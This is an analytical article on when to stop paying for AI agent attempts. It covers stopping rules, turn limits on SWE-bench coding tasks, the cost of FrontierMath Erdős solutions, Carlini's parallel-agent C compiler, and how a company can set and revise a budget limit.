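Making the repair ten times as valuable less than doubles the number of attempts. Lowering the success rate to 10% also increases the number of attempts, because a failure is then weaker evidence that the task is hopeless.

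The formula assumes that every attempt starts afresh. If the agent learns from its failures, its chance of success on a solvable task might rise by five percentage points with each attempt, from 30% to 35% and so on. The developer should then stop after seven failures instead of eight, because later attempts are more likely to succeed on a solvable task, which makes their failure stronger evidence that the task is unsolvable.

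Learning from failed attempts can also make the rule stop the agent too early. Suppose the next attempt has only a 3% chance of success, but its error log would raise the following attempt's chance to 20%. A developer looking one step ahead would stop, because the next attempt is worth only $1.50, less than it costs. But the two attempts together are worth about $11 and cost at most $4, so continuing is better. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which treats escalation as a stopping problem, calls this the option value of continuing.

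Some tasks produce results that vary in quality instead of succeeding or failing. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies a classic solution by the economist Martin Weitzman to repeated queries to one model. Under this solution, querying stops once the best result so far reaches a threshold at which the expected improvement from another query equals the query's cost. If results are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $50 and each query costs $1, the threshold is $40. Calculating the threshold requires knowing how the results are distributed. Without that knowledge, no stopping policy can guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the best for every distribution.

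Software can use past runs to estimate whether continuing is worthwhile. *GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small predictor on recorded attempts at simulated tasks such as online shopping. At set points in an attempt, the predictor estimates how much continuing would improve on the best score so far, and the software stops the attempt if the estimate is below a cutoff. The team replayed other recorded runs and chose the cutoff that made them cheapest while keeping the loss of quality within an allowance, such as 5%.

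The controller generally used fewer tokens than a competing monitor for the same quality. But the test cut recorded runs short instead of controlling live agents. Each combination of model and environment also needed its own predictor, trained on roughly 2,700 to 6,700 attempts, so the method suits a company that runs the same kind of task thousands of times. Leaving the calculation to the agent is less reliable. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that models struggle to weigh costs unaided in realistic tasks, although even small models could do so in a toy problem.

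### Turn limits for coding agents

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) tested turn limits on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. They first ran three models without a limit and recorded how many turns each run took. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those counts and told the agent after every turn how many turns it had left. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the limits were 44, 52 and about 64 turns. A final group of agents started with a lower limit and received one extension if they ran out.

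| Tasks solved and total cost | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 50th percentile, extendable to the 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |

Gao and Peng call the 75th percentile a "sweet spot" because it cut costs by 24% to 68% and changed the number of solved tasks only slightly. Whether it is the best limit depends on what a solution is worth. Without the limit, Claude solved four more tasks for another $138, or about $35 each, so removing the limit is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than that. For GPT-4.1, the additional solutions cost about $25 each. Gemini solved two fewer tasks without a limit, at more than three times the cost.

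These differences are small enough to be chance, since the researchers ran each setting only once. They also switched off caching, which makes long runs look more expensive than they would be in normal use. All three models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The extendable limit saved another 12% to 24% compared with a fixed limit at the 75th percentile. Gao and Peng attribute this to giving extra turns only to the tasks that need them. But an agent that finishes in 30 turns costs the same whether its limit is 52 or 64, so the saving must come from a change in how the agents worked or from chance. Gao and Peng's case study suggests a change in behavior. With a fixed limit of 64 turns, Claude spent more than 30 writing and debugging an elaborate test script and never produced a repair. With an extendable limit starting at 52, it made the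 changes one by one and used the extension for final checks. The extendable version succeeded four times in ten repeats and the fixed one twice, but ten repeats are too few to rule out chance.

Agents might therefore gain nothing from an extendable limit if they can't see it. Gao and Peng estimated the effect of a hidden limit by counting every success in the unlimited runs that took too many turns as a failure. With the limit at the 75th percentile, Claude would have solved 63 tasks instead of 71. This estimate assumes a run cut off at the limit produces nothing. According to *Scrouting* (2026), the official capped version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, has a limit of 50 model calls and $2. The agent isn't told about this limit, but when it gets there, the software submits whatever changes the agent has made.

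Researchers set very different limits for similar work. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allows 250 steps and two hours per task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) began with 60 turns, a limit that cut off 112 runs of the model Kimi K3. When the researchers reran them with 120 turns, 108 completed successfully.

The 60-turn limit had looked generous because the median run on each of the five tasks took between 12 and 38 turns. It mostly cut off runs with sparse instructions, which needed more turns. If the researchers had kept the limit, they would have underestimated how well the agent handled such instructions. However, the reruns started from scratch, so some might have finished within 60 turns the second time. The agent also solved these five tasks in at least 86% of runs, so extra turns were unusually likely to help.

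On harder tasks, extra turns may achieve little. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tested agents on large restructurings of existing code and found that some made edits and then undid them. Qwen3.5 took the most steps, about 140 to 155 on average, and had the lowest success rate, 20.6%, with one of the two agent programs.

### What $300 buys in mathematics

Limits matter more when success is rare. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open mathematical conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write a proof or disproof that software could verify. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none.

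Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a cost of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

The comparison suggests that additional solutions get more expensive, which is plausible because the easiest conjectures get solved first. But it is not a controlled experiment. The later attempts had different budgets and agent settings, and Epoch tried some conjectures more often than others, so the totals don't show whether longer attempts or more attempts produced the extra solutions.

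The $20,000 figure is also too low. Astra's prices weren't public yet, so the software priced its tokens at the rates of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572, and the whole run must have cost about $36,000 to $38,000. Astra solved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score because it was over the limit. Astra could check its remaining budget, but the tool showed about $140 left when Astra had actually spent $300. With the correct number, it might have paced its work differently.

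All attempts together produced 14 successful solutions, some of them to the same conjecture:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A strict $300 limit would have kept 10 of the 14 successes but only two of the five solved conjectures. Agents succeed more often at easy tasks, so those tasks dominate any list of successful runs and make a low limit look better than it is.

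The 14 successes cost $4,566, about 2% of the money. Nearly all the rest went to failed attempts, including 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. When most attempts fail, the limit matters mainly because it determines how much each failure costs. At $300 per attempt, with two successes in 68 attempts, the benchmark run was worthwhile only if a solution is worth at least about $10,000, as the stopping rule would also imply.

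### A C compiler for just under $20,000

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about the same amount on a single project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent ran in a "while true" loop, which had no exit and started a new session whenever the last one finished. The prompt told the model to keep going until the compiler was perfect. One agent ended its loop by accident when it killed the program running it.

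The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at about $10 per session. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Each session started with a fresh context, so the agents didn't keep resending one growing history.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent working alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. He limited how much text the tests printed. He also added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them, since the agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to block changes that broke working code.

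Progress stalled when the agents started on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. More sessions would have added cost without much progress. Carlini instead wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files, which made further sessions worth paying for again.

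Near the end, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing functions. The agents never got one component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs under its 32-kilobyte limit. Their version was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several such shortcomings but only partly succeeded, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He doesn't say how much of the money he spent on these last efforts, so readers can't tell from his account when he should have stopped.

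The project deliberately tested what the model could do, and a researcher followed the work and changed the tests when it stalled.

### Setting and revising a limit

A developer with records of past runs can find a reasonable first limit by estimating how many more runs would succeed with each increase. Suppose a company has let its agent attempt 140 repairs with a generous limit. Tests confirm that 100 succeeded, and the other 40 would have kept running until they hit the limit, however high it was. Of the successful runs, 90 cost no more than $9, 95 no more than $12 and 99 no more than $25.

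| Limit per run | Successful repairs | Most that the increase can cost | Cost per additional repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 90 | | |
| $12 | 95 | 50 unfinished runs × $3 = $150 | $30 |
| $25 | 99 | 45 unfinished runs × $13 = $585 | $146 |

If a repair is worth $50, the company should raise the limit from $9 to $12 but not to $25. That puts the first limit at the 95th percentile of successful runs. If more runs failed or repairs were worth less, a lower percentile would be better.

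An extension can recover some of the repairs that a $12 limit cuts off. Suppose ten of the 45 unfinished runs show evidence of progress, such as fewer failing tests, and these include the four that would succeed by $25. Giving only those ten another $13 each costs at most $130, or about $33 per additional repair. The extension is now worthwhile because it excludes the 35 runs that showed no progress. An agent's request for more money shouldn't be enough to qualify a run, and the extended limit should be final unless a person approves more.

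The records used to set a limit have to include the expensive runs. *TurnCost* (2026) analyzed a collection of coding runs that leaves out every run that reached its maximum number of turns, even if the repair worked. In the remaining data, doubling the number of turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3. A company that sets its next limit from runs that finished under the old one will also miss the longest runs, and may lower the limit every time. It should also set separate limits for different kinds of task, or count each task once, so that many cheap successes on easy tasks don't hide the cost of hard ones.

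After a month, the company can take 20 runs that the limit cut off, resume them with another $12 each and see how many succeed. The test costs at most $240. If five or more succeed, each success costs at most $48 and the limit is probably too low. If only one does, the limit can stay.

The company should also review runs that a guardrail blocked. A larger budget won't help those runs finish, and counting them as successes that used little of the budget would lower the limit.

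Estimates need updating when a new model is released or prices change. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Astra's 172 earlier failed attempts might have suggested that the conjectures it left unsolved were out of reach for AI.
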